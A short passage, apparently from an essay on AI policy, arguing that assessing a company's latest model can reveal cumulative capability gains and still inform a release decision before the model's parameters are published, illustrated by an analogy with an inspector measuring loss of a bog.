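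Within one company's series, though, the latest model usually contains most of the gains of earlier models, so a full assessment of it can reveal the total gain even if nobody tracked each step. An inspector who reaches a bog after the last of several small projects can measure how much has been lost, but it is too late to decide whether to allow that loss. A late assessment of an AI model may still be in time for such a decision, provided that the company hasn't yet released the model's parameters and nobody has already used the model to do serious harm.
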